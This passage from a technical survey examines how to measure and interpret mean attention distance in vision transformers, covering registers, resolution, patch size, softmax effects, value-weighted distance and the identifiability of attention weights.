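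Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, reach a different conclusion about what high-norm tokens contain. They broke tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model down into recurring features, and those of high-norm patches mostly corresponded to texture and background. Removing the five most active features changed the model's later patch representations by only 0.31%. But the small model is a poor choice for studying this effect, because Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none that stood out in the small one. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, which yields a set whether or not any of them are unusual. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every token with a fairly high norm holds image-wide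 information, but it is weak evidence about the giant model.

Six patches out of 256 can noticeably affect an average if they receive much more than an equal share of attention. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that two or three patches per image in CLIP's ViT-L/14 attract a large proportion of the attention from all tokens, starting around the middle of the network.

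Suppose every query in a head gives 60% of its attention to one high-norm patch and 40% to a direct neighbour. On the 14 × 14 grid, the mean attention distance is about 58 pixels if the high-norm patch is in the middle of the image and 103 pixels if it is in a corner. The position of the image's blank area alone nearly doubles the distance. Blank areas are probably more common towards the edges of photographs, so high-norm patches should tend to make heads look more global than the rest of their attention is.

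These patches can be treated like the class token, by removing their columns, rescaling, and reporting their share separately. The head in the example then has a distance of 16 pixels and a share of 60%. Deciding which columns to remove is difficult. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in the large DINOv2 model that attract a lot of attention from the class token without having a high norm, so selecting by norm alone would miss some. Selecting by attention alone would remove patches on the main object, which many queries attend to for good reason. The columns also need to be removed from the recorded attention weights, not in the running model. When Lu and colleagues blocked the most-attended patch, another patch took over its role, and the distance would then depend on the position of that new patch.

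### With and without registers

Darcet and colleagues' solution was to add register tokens, which give the model somewhere else to store this information. These tokens start as learned vectors and have no position in the image, and the model discards them at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches. A single register was enough to remove the visible irregularities from the attention maps, but the researchers used four in most experiments.

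Mean attention distance leaves out registers as well as the class token. If the head in the example sent 60% of its attention to a register, its distance would be 16 pixels with rescaling and 6.4 without, compared with 58 to 103 pixels in a model that used a patch instead. A model with registers could therefore look much more local than one without, even if the same information reaches every patch.

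There seems to be no published direct test of this, which would compare mean attention distances for one model with and without registers. The existing measurements are of patch tokens and accuracy. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers, then ran a method that locates objects by comparing patch features. On the VOC 2007 image collection, registers raised the method's score from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT III, but lowered it slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1. ImageNet accuracy barely changed in any of them. Registers can therefore greatly change the spatial organisation of patch tokens with little effect on classification accuracy, so attention distances probably change too.

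The missing comparison, between attention distances with and without registers, shouldn't be hard to make. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and gives a way to get the effect of registers without retraining. Both sets of distances could therefore come from the same weights, so differences between training runs wouldn't affect the comparison.

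Registers also affect the class token's query, the only one that counts in the last layer. Lappe and Giese measured how the class token divides its last-layer attention in DINOv2 models with registers. In the small and base models, most of it goes to patches. In the large and giant models, more goes to the registers than to the patches, and for some images in the giant model the patches get almost none. Lappe and Giese then recalculated the attention step's output for the class token using patches alone. The result closely matched the full output in the two smaller models but not in the larger ones, and for one example image in the giant model the two outputs were at right angles. A map of the class token's attention to patches, or a spread such as $S$, should therefore be reported with the registers' share of attention, for the same reason that a distance should be reported with the class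 token's share.

Code must also account for register tokens. With one class token, four registers and 256 patches, a function that removes only the first token fails the perfect-square check and stops. Removing the first five tokens is more dangerous if the model places its registers at the end, because the function then deletes four real patches, counts the four registers as patches, and raises no error.

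Some recent models give registers a kind of coordinate. These models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. *ViT-5* (2026) gives registers their own rotations because unrotated registers were more similar to some patches than to others simply because of the patches' positions. These coordinates don't correspond to any place in the image, so they can't be used to measure distance.

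Tokens that have no position in the image, such as registers, can still help patches retain information about their own positions. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* measured how much more similar the states of neighbouring patches are than those of distant patches, after shuffling the image content so that only position could explain the difference. Early in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, four-fifths of this difference depended on the registers.

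## The same head at another resolution or patch size

A vision transformer can process larger images than it trained on without any change to its weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues keep the patch size fixed when they do this, so a larger image has more patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, and a 384-pixel image gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576.

A head's mean attention distance usually changes too, for three reasons. The larger grid allows longer distances, the patches have positions that didn't occur in training, and the softmax spreads each query's attention over almost three times as many patches. The distance alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

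### More room on the grid

A head that attends evenly to every patch has a mean distance of 116.5 pixels on the grid for a 224-pixel image and 200 pixels on the grid for a 384-pixel image. Its attention pattern is the same, so the 72% increase comes entirely from the larger grid. A mean distance of 117 pixels therefore matches even attention at 224 pixels but is only 58% of the even-attention value at 384.

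How to compare the two distances depends on how the image got larger. Resizing a 224-pixel photograph to 384 pixels stretches its contents, so about 27 pixels now cover the part of the scene that 16 covered before. If the larger image instead shows more of the scene at the same scale, 16 pixels still cover the same amount of it.

### Positions that didn't occur in training

A model with learned position vectors has one for each of the 196 places on its 14 × 14 training grid. For a 24 × 24 grid, which needs 576, Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate between the learned vectors in two dimensions. The new grid spans the same image, so moving one patch along it covers 14/24, or 58%, of the distance between neighboring patches on the training grid.

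Suppose a head has learned to attend to the left-hand neighbour by matching position vectors. After interpolation, the best match lies 1.71 patches to the left, so the head would probably divide its attention between the patches one and two steps away, and its mean attention distance would rise from 16 to roughly 27 pixels.

Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, has a different effect. It rotates their numbers in pairs. With the pairs written as complex numbers, one pair's contribution to the score between query $n$ and key $m$ is

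$$\mathrm{Re}\left[\, q_n k_m^{*}\, e^{\,i(\theta^x \Delta x + \theta^y \Delta y)} \right]$$

where the star means the complex conjugate, $\theta^x$ and $\theta^y$ are the pair's rotation speeds, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical offsets between the two patches. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, count these offsets in patches. One step to the left therefore produces the same rotation at any resolution, and the head from the example would keep its distance of 16 pixels. It would now cover a smaller part of the enlarged scene.

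The same kind of head can have a mean attention distance of 27 pixels in one model and 16 in another, only because the two models handle new positions differently.

Rotary encoding must also handle new offsets, because the largest offset along one axis is 13 patches on the training grid and 23 on the larger one. In the version with fixed speeds, the fastest pairs turn by one radian per patch, so they already cover every angle within 13 patches. The slowest turn by only about a hundredth of a radian per patch, and at an offset of 23 they reach angles that never occurred in training.

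Information about absolute position may also change with grid size. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found that rotary models seem to derive this information from the image's border. At the input to the fifth layer, a patch's row and column could be read from its token 95–100% of the time for border patches, compared with 14–56% for interior patches. Border patches make up 27% of a 14 × 14 grid but only 16% of a 24 × 24 grid, so a head that relies on absolute position could behave differently on the larger grid.

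How a model handles positions affects its accuracy. Heo and colleagues trained ViT-Base models on 224-pixel images and tested them at other sizes. At 224 pixels, the model with learned position vectors reached 83.4% on ImageNet and the best rotary version reached 83.8%. At 512 pixels, they reached 80.5% and 82.9%. Both models had the same number of patches at each size, so the wider gap at 512 pixels probably comes from how they handle positions.

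### More patches in the same softmax

The softmax can change a head's distance even if every score stays the same. Take a head that gives the query's own patch a score 6 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Leaving out the class token, the weight on the query's own patch is

$$A_{ii} = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + N - 1}$$

Since $e^6$ is about 403, this is 403/(403 + 195), or 0.67, with 196 patches. With 576 patches it is 403/(403 + 575), or 0.41. Each of the other patches gets a weight of $1/(e^6 + N - 1)$. If $\delta_N$ is the uniform baseline for the grid, the head's mean attention distance is

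$$D = \frac{N\,\delta_N}{e^6 + N - 1}$$

which gives 38 pixels on the smaller grid and 118 on the larger one. No parameter has changed, yet the distance is three times as long.

Part of that increase is geometric. If the head had kept 67% of its attention on the query's own patch, its distance on the larger grid would be 65 pixels. The softmax accounts for the rest of the rise to 118 pixels. The head's attention entropy, on the scale from 0 to 1, also rises from 0.45 to 0.69.

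*Win-Win* (2023), which trains on small windows of large images, reports this effect in a model with rotary encoding. The model trained on about 1,000 tokens at a time and then processed 3,600. In a simplified case where only position affects the attention scores, a token's attention weight on itself was clearly different at full size, because the softmax divides by a sum over many more tokens. Adjusting the softmax's temperature, which multiplies all attention scores by the same factor, restored the weight but improved the model's segmentation scores by only 0 to 0.5 points.

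### Whether the new patches share the high score

The example assumes that only one patch has a high score at either resolution. But in a larger image, several patches cover the area that one patch covered before, and they may all get high scores.

Doubling the image's side length to 448 pixels turns each original patch into exactly four, which makes the calculation easy. The grid becomes 28 × 28, with a uniform baseline of 233 pixels.

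| Image size | Patches with the high score | Weight on the original patch's area | Mean distance | Ratio to the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | The query's own | 0.67 | 38 pixels | 0.33 |
| 448 pixels | All four in the same area | 0.67 | 86 pixels | 0.37 |
| 448 pixels | Only the query's own | at least 0.34 | 154 pixels | 0.66 |

When all four patches share the high score, the area keeps its total weight. Bruce (2026) proves the general case in *Spread Too Thin*. If every patch becomes $k$ identical copies, the entropy rises by $\ln k$, but each region of the image gets the same total attention as before. The distance in the table is still slightly more than twice the original 38 pixels. Attention among the four patches now counts as 13.7 pixels on average, while attention within the single original patch counted as 0.

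Copying also shows that dividing entropy by $\ln N$ doesn't make it independent of resolution, although Santiago Toledo and Martínez present the division as a way to interpret entropy regardless of the number of patches. Suppose a head has an entropy of 2.35 with 196 patches, which is 0.45 after the division. Replacing every patch with four copies raises the entropy to 3.74 and the maximum to 6.66, so the divided value becomes 0.56. The difference between the maximum and the entropy stays at 2.93, so it is better for comparing heads across resolutions.

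### What experiments have measured

In their rotary study, Heo and colleagues measured attention distance in the same three models at several resolutions. They compared a ViT-Base with learned position vectors to two rotary versions on ImageNet's validation images. At 224 pixels, the rotary models had longer distances in the middle layers and shorter ones in the second layer and the late layers. The pattern was the same at the other resolutions, but the differences were larger. The rotary models also had higher entropy in the middle layers.

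Heo and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding makes attention reach farther and involve more tokens, and they suspect that this helps accuracy. But a head whose attention becomes more even will often gain both distance and entropy, so these results don't show that rotary heads select distant patches. They also plot curves for whole layers, give no values in the text, and compare the encodings at each resolution instead of following a head from one resolution to the next. There seem to be no published numbers for how one head's mean attention distance changes with resolution.

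There are good measurements of entropy, however. Bruce tested eleven public classifiers with up to 16 times as many patches as in training, which for most of them meant going from 224 to 896 pixels. In the six models with learned position vectors and a class token, Bruce measured the entropy of the class token's attention over the patches, which is higher when the attention is spread more evenly. This entropy rose by 0.98 to 1.00 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of patches, while the highest score barely changed.

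Copying the patches would produce a slope of exactly 1. In the example with a single high-scoring patch, the entropy slope is about 1.9 between 196 and 576 patches, so that example is probably extreme, at least compared with how the class token attends in a typical head. The measured slopes don't prove that each region kept its share of attention, since other patterns can also have a slope near 1. They are also medians over heads and layers, and they describe the class token's attention, while mean attention distance uses the attention of patches.

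Bruce counted a head as local if, at the training resolution, patches typically gave at least half of their attention to the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around them. In DeiT-S, a small model trained on labels, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 31.3% on enlarged images with 16 times as many patches. Multiplying all attention scores by about 1.5 to concentrate attention recovered roughly 21 points. Doing this only in the local heads recovered 15 points, and doing it only in the other heads recovered 6. This suggests that attention in local heads becomes less concentrated on larger grids and that this model's accuracy depends on that concentration.

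Rotary models have the same problem. A rotary ViT-Base fell from 83.7% to 56.9% in this test, and the multiplier raised it to 67.4%. Rotary encoding gives new patches usable positions, but it doesn't stop the softmax from dividing attention among more patches.

The number of patches alone explains only a small part of the loss in accuracy. Bruce also repeated each patch token 16 times inside the model, without enlarging the image. This lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by 6 points, compared with 48 for real enlargement on the same test images. Repeating tokens would also be a useful control for attention distance. If the copies keep their original coordinates and the weights cover only patches, dividing attention among the copies doesn't change the distance, so any change must have another cause, such as the class token losing influence.

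### Registers and the range of training sizes

More patches also reduce the share of attention that goes to tokens that have no position in the image, since there are still only one class token and a handful of registers. Bruce measured the registers' share in three DINOv2 models, whose training included images of up to 518 pixels. Above that size, the log-odds of the share fell by 0.35 to 0.50 for each unit increase in the log of the number of tokens.

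At a rate of 0.50, quadrupling the number of tokens halves the odds. If the registers' share starts at 60% (odds of 1.5), it falls to 43% (odds of 0.75), and the patches' share rises from 40% to 57%. If the code drops the registers without rescaling the remaining weights, this change alone would make the measured distance 43% longer, on top of the geometric increase.

The registers' share hardly fell between 224 and 336 pixels, both within the range of training sizes. A model trained on several resolutions may therefore have learned to compensate, and its attention distances may be easier to compare within that range.

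### Correcting the scores before measuring

It might seem sensible to undo the softmax's effect before calculating a distance. For a head whose top patch leads $n_0$ equally scored patches by $g$ in training, Bruce derives the multiplier that keeps the top patch's weight the same among $n$ others:

$$c = 1 + \frac{\ln(n/n_0)}{g}$$

In the earlier example, $g = 6$, so going from 195 other patches to 575 requires a multiplier of 1.18. This multiplier restores the weight of 0.67 and reduces the distance from 118 to 65 pixels, leaving only the geometric part of the increase.

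But every head needs its own multiplier, and real heads don't give every patch but one the same score. Bruce's general rule is to multiply every score by $\ln N/\ln N_0$, where $N_0$ is the number of tokens in training. In the example, this multiplier is 1.20, which is slightly too large and gives a weight of 0.70 and a distance of 59 pixels. With 16 times as many patches, the rule gives 1.52, while the multipliers that worked best for five public models ranged from 1.2 to 1.7.

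The rule also doesn't restore the attention a model learned. In small models trained for comparison, it reversed only 17% to 26% of the rise in entropy, and it left the class token's attention even less like its pattern at 224 pixels. A distance measured after such a correction describes a modified model. Measuring at the training resolution is a safer way to describe what a head learned.

### What larger patches hide

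Patch size determines how finely attention distance can measure locality. With 32-pixel patches, the shortest nonzero distance is 32 pixels. The model can also combine information from different parts of a patch when it turns the patch into a token, but attention distance doesn't include this mixing, even though two random points in the patch are 17 pixels apart on average.

Larger patches also mean fewer keys. On a 224-pixel image, 32-pixel patches form a 7 × 7 grid. If a head scores the query's own patch 6 higher than every other patch, that patch gets a weight of 0.89 on this grid. The head's mean distance is then 12.5 pixels, compared with 38 pixels for 16-pixel patches. Dividing by the uniform baseline doesn't remove the difference, because the baseline is nearly the same for both patch sizes. Separately trained models can learn different scores, which might make up for the difference.

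Patch size complicates the 2021 comparison between training datasets. Of the three models that Raghu and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, the one that still had local heads was both the smallest and the only one with 32-pixel patches. The usual explanation, that a smaller model needs less data to learn local attention, may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of patch size. Training the same Base model with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches would help separate them.

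### Choosing a unit

The table shows how the mean attention distance of four heads changes between 224 and 384 pixels, in the units papers commonly use. The values for the two heads that attend to a neighbour don't account for the image's edges.

| Head | Pixels | Patches | Fraction of the grid's diagonal | Ratio to the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends evenly to all patches | 116.5 → 200 | 7.28 → 12.50 | 0.396 → 0.384 | 1 → 1 |
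| Attends one patch to the left at both sizes | 16 → 16 | 1 → 1 | 0.054 → 0.031 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| Attends to the same part of the enlarged scene | 16 → 27 | 1 → 1.71 | 0.054 → 0.053 | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Scores its own patch 6 above the rest | 38 → 118 | 2.4 → 7.4 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.59 |

Measuring distance in pixels works well for comparing models with the same image size and patch size. It also allows a rough comparison across patch sizes if the image size is fixed, except for very short distances.

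Measuring distance in patches helps identify heads that attend at a fixed offset, such as the second head in the table. It is a poor choice for comparing heads across patch sizes, since a distance of two patches is 32 pixels with 16-pixel patches and 64 pixels with 32-pixel patches.

Fractions of the diagonal work better for comparing the same scene at different sizes. Santiago Toledo and Martínez use them to compare image collections, and state that this requires the same grid of patches. Their CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide with 4-pixel patches, and their Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 pixels wide with 8-pixel patches, so both have an 8 × 8 grid. A value of 0.2 is the same share of the picture in both, about two patches, which is about 8 pixels in CIFAR and 16 in Tiny-ImageNet.

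The diagonal is a slightly unreliable reference for comparing heads across different grids. It runs between the centres of the corner patches, so it leaves out half a patch at each end, which matters more on a coarse grid. The uniform baseline is 0.418 of the diagonal on an 8 × 8 grid, 0.396 on a 14 × 14 grid and 0.384 on a 24 × 24 grid. A head whose mean attention distance is 0.40 of the diagonal is therefore below the baseline on the 8 × 8 grid and above it on the other two.

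The ratio to the uniform baseline avoids this problem and lets readers compare a head with uniform attention on any grid. But it doesn't correct for the softmax, as the last row of the table shows, and neither does any other unit. A reader can work out all four units from the distance in pixels, the image size and the patch size.

### Images that aren't square

A vision transformer can also process rectangular images. The number of patches is the image's area divided by the area of a patch. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the 1280 × 720 street scenes in *Win-Win* give 80 × 45, or 3,600, patches.

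The uniform baseline depends on the image's shape as well as its area. For a 1280 × 720 image it is 532 pixels, compared with 501 for a square image of the same area, because more pairs of patches are far apart in a long rectangle. A distance given as a fraction of the side is ambiguous here, since 532 pixels is 0.42 of the width and 0.74 of the height. If the images have different shapes, it makes sense to divide each image's distance by its own baseline before averaging.

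Squashing the image into a square hides the problem without solving it. When a 1280 × 720 photograph becomes a 224 × 224 input, a step of one 16-pixel patch covers 91 pixels of the original horizontally but 51 vertically, and both steps count equally in the measured distance.

Rectangular images can also produce wrong results without any warning. Raghu's widely copied function checks only that the number of patches is a perfect square. The 80 × 45 grid has 3,600 patches, which is 60 squared, so the function would accept it and treat it as 60 × 60. Vertically adjacent patches would then be at least 20 patches apart in the distance table. A head that attends only to the patch directly below the query would get a mean distance of over 400 pixels instead of 16.

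## Weighting distance by what each patch contributes

Mean attention distance counts each patch by its attention weight alone, but a head's output also depends on the value vectors. What patch $j$ adds to patch $i$ through a head is the vector

$$A_{ij}\, f_j, \qquad f_j = v_j W$$

where $v_j$ is the patch's value vector and $W$ is the head's part of the output projection. The head's output for patch $i$ is the sum of these vectors over all tokens. If $f_j$ is a tenth of the usual length, a patch with 80% of the attention adds less than an ordinary patch with 10%.

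### Measuring contributions in a language model

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} f_j \rVert$. Because attention weights are positive, this length is the weight times the length of $f_j$.

They applied it to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia of up to 128 tokens each. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of $f_j$ was on average 22% of the mean length. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of 13.

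BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the tokens that separate passages, although earlier work had found that changing these weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues' main finding was that the separators contribute little despite their large weights because their vectors are short. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for BERT's class token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

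Kobayashi and colleagues tested both measures on a model that translates German to English. For each English word, they tried to identify the matching German word by either the largest attention weight or the longest contribution vector. In the best layer, the error rate against a reference set of correct matches was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions.

Distances between image patches may not need the same correction. The largest discrepancies in BERT came from special tokens, and mean attention distance already leaves out the class token. For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated. The correction matters for images mainly if some patches, like BERT's separator tokens, receive a lot of attention but contribute little.

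### Value-weighted distance

To apply the idea to distance, multiply each attention weight by the length of $f_j$ and take the average distance with these new weights. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between patches $i$ and $j$, the value-weighted distance is

$$D^{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\lVert f_j\rVert\, d_{ij}}{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\lVert f_j\rVert}$$

where both inner sums run over patches only. The division makes each query's new weights sum to 1.

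Take a query that divides its attention between a distant patch with a short vector and its direct neighbour, which has a long one.

| Patch | Distance | Attention weight | Length of $f_j$ | Weight × length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 160 pixels | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Neighbour | 16 pixels | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 83% |

The mean attention distance is 0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 16, or about 131 pixels. On a 14 × 14 grid, that is above the uniform baseline of 116.5, so most papers would call this attention global. The value-weighted distance is 40 pixels, because most of the contribution comes from 16 pixels away.

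The example is extreme, and a short formula shows how extreme. For a single query, the two distances differ by

$$D^{v}_i - D_i = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_f}{\mu_f} \cdot \sigma_d$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between length and distance, $\sigma_f/\mu_f$ is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the distances. These statistics all use the attention weights as probabilities. In the example, $\rho$ is −1, $\sigma_f/\mu_f$ is 1.58 and $\sigma_d$ is 57.6 pixels, so the difference is −91 pixels.

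BERT's average ratio was 0.22, about a seventh of that. If lengths varied as much across patches as across BERT's tokens, a corner patch that attends evenly to the whole grid (where $\sigma_d$ is 64 pixels) would have a value-weighted distance within 14 pixels of its mean attention distance of 161. The two distances would be equal if length and distance were uncorrelated. So weighting by value vectors should change the measured distance a lot only in heads with unusually uneven lengths.

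Averaging the attention matrices over images before computing the distance works for unweighted distance but not for value-weighted distance, because the lengths of the value vectors change from image to image.

Value weighting also changes the baseline for uniform attention. On the 3 × 3 grid, uniform attention gives a distance of 1.45 patches, but the value-weighted distance is 1.38 if the centre patch's value vector is three times as long as the others. A fair baseline would therefore use uniform attention with the model's own value vectors.

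Because of the division, it doesn't matter whether the code rescales a query's weights after removing the class token. Rescaling multiplies them all by the same number, which cancels out. But the division also hides when a head contributes almost nothing. Shrinking all of a head's value vectors to a thousandth of their length would leave $D^v$ unchanged, so it makes sense to report the length of the head's output as well.

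### Attention on patches that add little

Some vision transformer heads seem to use patches as BERT uses separators. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023, *Quantizable Transformers*) found such heads while trying to store a network's internal numbers in 8 bits each, which works badly if a few numbers are far larger than the rest. In ViT-S/16, a small model trained on ImageNet, most of these extreme numbers were at uninformative patches, such as background. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches, and their value vectors were clearly shorter on average than those of other patches.

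Bondarenko and colleagues explain this as a way for a head to leave a token nearly unchanged. The softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. If most of the weight falls on patches with short value vectors, the head's output stays small. Pushing the other weights close to zero requires large differences between scores, which training produces by making a few activations in the previous layer very large.

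They tested the explanation by giving models two easier ways to add nothing: a "clipped" softmax that can output exact zeros, and a learned gate that can scale down a head's output for each token. If the explanation is right, the extreme numbers should shrink.

| ViT-S/16 | Largest number in attention output | Accuracy | Accuracy with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 359 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
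| Clipped softmax | 74 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| Gated attention | 80 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

The numbers are averages over two training runs. They support the explanation well, since both changes sharply reduced the extreme values without lowering accuracy.

The evidence about value vectors is more limited. It consists of examples from individual images, and the main example shows a head in the last layer. If the model classifies from its class token, the patches' own attention in that layer doesn't affect the prediction.

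Bondarenko and colleagues also note that the value vectors weren't as close to zero as in BERT, which limits the correction. Suppose a query gives 90% of its attention to a background patch and 10% to patches with vectors of ordinary length. If the background patch's vector is half the ordinary length, the patch still accounts for 82% of the weighted total, and the value-weighted distance depends mostly on where that patch is. The vector would have to be much shorter, about a twentieth of the ordinary length, for the patch's share to fall to 31%.

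Value lengths could also help to test the rival explanation, that models store information about the whole image in some background patches, which Darcet and colleagues identified by their high norms. A head that reads this information should get a long value vector from those patches, while a head that attends to them to avoid changing the representation should get a short one. Different heads in the same model could do either.

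Gates and clipping would make distances harder to interpret. A gate multiplies everything a query receives through the head by the same number, so neither distance changes even if the gate is almost closed. Clipping can leave a head with no distance to measure. At one setting from the language-model experiments, the clipped softmax sets every weight below about 0.029 to zero. A head that attends evenly to 197 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.005, so all its weights would become zero and it would output nothing.

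### Influence from patches with little attention

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, studied the vision transformers inside vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them. In each layer, they took the quarter of the visual tokens that received the least attention, and compared their share of the attention, $\alpha$, with the relative size of their contribution,

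$$\eta = \frac{\lVert A_L V_L \rVert}{\lVert A V \rVert}$$

where $V$ contains the value vectors, $L$ marks the low-attention tokens, and the lengths are summed over heads in both the numerator and the denominator. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues, they measured lengths before the output projection.

In the middle layers (11 to 17 of 24 in the LLaVA-1.5 models), attention concentrates on a few tokens. The share $\alpha$ drops sharply, but $\eta$ drops less, so $\eta/\alpha$ rises. Two other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

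The ratio can be high because heavily attended tokens have short value vectors, even if those of the low-attention tokens are of ordinary length. Suppose all value vectors point in the same direction. One token gets 78% of the attention, but its value vector has a length of 0.1. The low-attention quarter gets 2% and the remaining tokens get 20%, and all of their value vectors have a length of 1. Then $\eta$ is 0.02/0.298, or 6.7%, which is 3.4 times $\alpha$. The short vectors that Bondarenko and colleagues found at heavily attended patches could therefore produce a high ratio.

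Kim and colleagues then changed the value vectors and examined the captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 photographs. Normally, 45.0% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. When they replaced the low-attention tokens' value vectors in the middle layers with the image's average value vector, this fell to 30.8%. It fell to 39.6% when they did the same to randomly chosen tokens, and to 42.4% when they did it to the most-attended quarter.

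They also multiplied the low-attention tokens' contribution by five, leaving the weights and value vectors unchanged. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose to 57.6%, and a score for how well the captions matched the objects in the picture fell from 74.2 to 34.7. In the first layer where this happens, the attention weights are the same as in the normal model, so the mean attention distance is identical even though the captions became much worse.

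Value-weighted distance might not reflect much of this influence either, because it is still an average. In the example above, the low-attention tokens receive 2% of the attention and contribute 6.7% of the output. Even if they were 100 pixels farther away than the other tokens, their extra share would raise the average by only about 5 pixels.

Some researchers now use contributions instead of weights to make attention maps. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a vision transformer in which patches exchange information only through a small set of extra tokens, called cores. They map the patches each core draws on using value-weighted attention, with lengths measured after the output projection. Mean attention distance can't be calculated for the patches in this model because they never attend to each other. With 64 cores, the model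 still reaches 82.18% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.30% for a standard vision transformer trained the same way.

None of these three vision studies combines the lengths with distance, so they don't show how often a head that looks global by its weights is local by its contributions. Measuring this should take little extra computation, since a model already computes its value vectors.

### Contributions that cancel

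A vector's length doesn't reflect its direction, so weighting by length can count contributions that cancel in the output. Suppose a query gives 40% of its attention to each of two patches 160 pixels away and 20% to a neighbour 16 pixels away. All three value vectors have a length of 1, but those of the two distant patches point in opposite directions, so they cancel and the whole output comes from the neighbour. The value-weighted distance is still 131 pixels, the same as the mean attention distance.

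One remedy is to count only the part of each contribution that points in the direction of the head's output. These parts add up to the output's length, and weighting by them gives a distance of 16 pixels in the example. However, a patch whose contribution points against the output gets a negative share. With negative shares, the result is no longer a true average and can be shorter or longer than every distance included in it.

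The same choice comes up when combining heads. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors that a token contributes through all of a layer's heads before they measure the length. If two heads pass on opposite vectors from the same patch, the vectors cancel and the patch gets zero weight, whereas summing the lengths would give it twice the weight it would get from either head alone.

A component shared by all the value vectors causes a different problem. Because a query's weights over all tokens sum to 1, this component adds the same vector to the output wherever the attention goes, but it also makes the lengths of the value vectors more alike. Many models include one explicitly, as a learned bias in the value calculation. Suppose each patch's value vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of its own, with a length between 0 and 2. The total lengths then range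 only from 10 to about 10.2, so the value-weighted distance would be nearly the same as the mean attention distance, even if half the patches added nothing of their own. Subtracting the average value vector before measuring the lengths would avoid this.

A long contribution may not be relevant, either. In the translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for the German word that matched the English word the model was about to produce. The layer with the longest contributions on average had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best layer. The length also doesn't show whether later layers use what a head adds.

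### Different weights with the same output

More generally, cancellation means that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. In a simple case, a query attends to three patches, and each patch's value vector is a single number.

| Patch | Distance | Value | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own | 0 pixels | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Neighbour | 16 pixels | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
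| Distant | 160 pixels | 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both sets of weights give an output of 2, but the mean attention distance is 22 pixels with weights A and 74 with weights B. Using the value vectors to weight the distances makes the difference larger, with distances of 26 and 110 pixels.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that this is normal when a head has more tokens than its value vectors have dimensions. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. On a 224-pixel image, each query in ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches has 197 weights, one for each patch and one for the class token. The value vectors have 64 dimensions, so keeping the output fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds another. That leaves at least 197 − 65 = 132 independent ways to change the weights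 without changing the output.

The new weights must also be positive. The original weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive, and valid alternatives exist. These alternatives can be very close to the original, though. If a query gives nearly all its attention to one token, the other weights can barely decrease, and the distance may be able to change only slightly.

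The size of the problem depends on the model. For a 384-pixel image with 577 tokens, the number of independent changes rises to 512. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens on a 224-pixel image, fewer than its 64 value dimensions, so its weights are identifiable unless one token's value vector is a combination of the others. In Raghu and colleagues' comparison, the argument therefore applies to ViT-L/16 but not to ViT-B/32.

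For any query, one could calculate the shortest and longest mean distances compatible with its output, a linear programming problem that standard software solves quickly. A narrow range would mean that the ambiguity hardly matters for distance, while a wide one would make it hard to describe the output itself as local or global.

Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention* to resolve the ambiguity. It removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, so weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. In the three-patch example, weights A and B both become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. In BERT, effective attention became less similar to ordinary attention as passages grew longer than 64 tokens. The large weights on separators in the middle layers also disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths.

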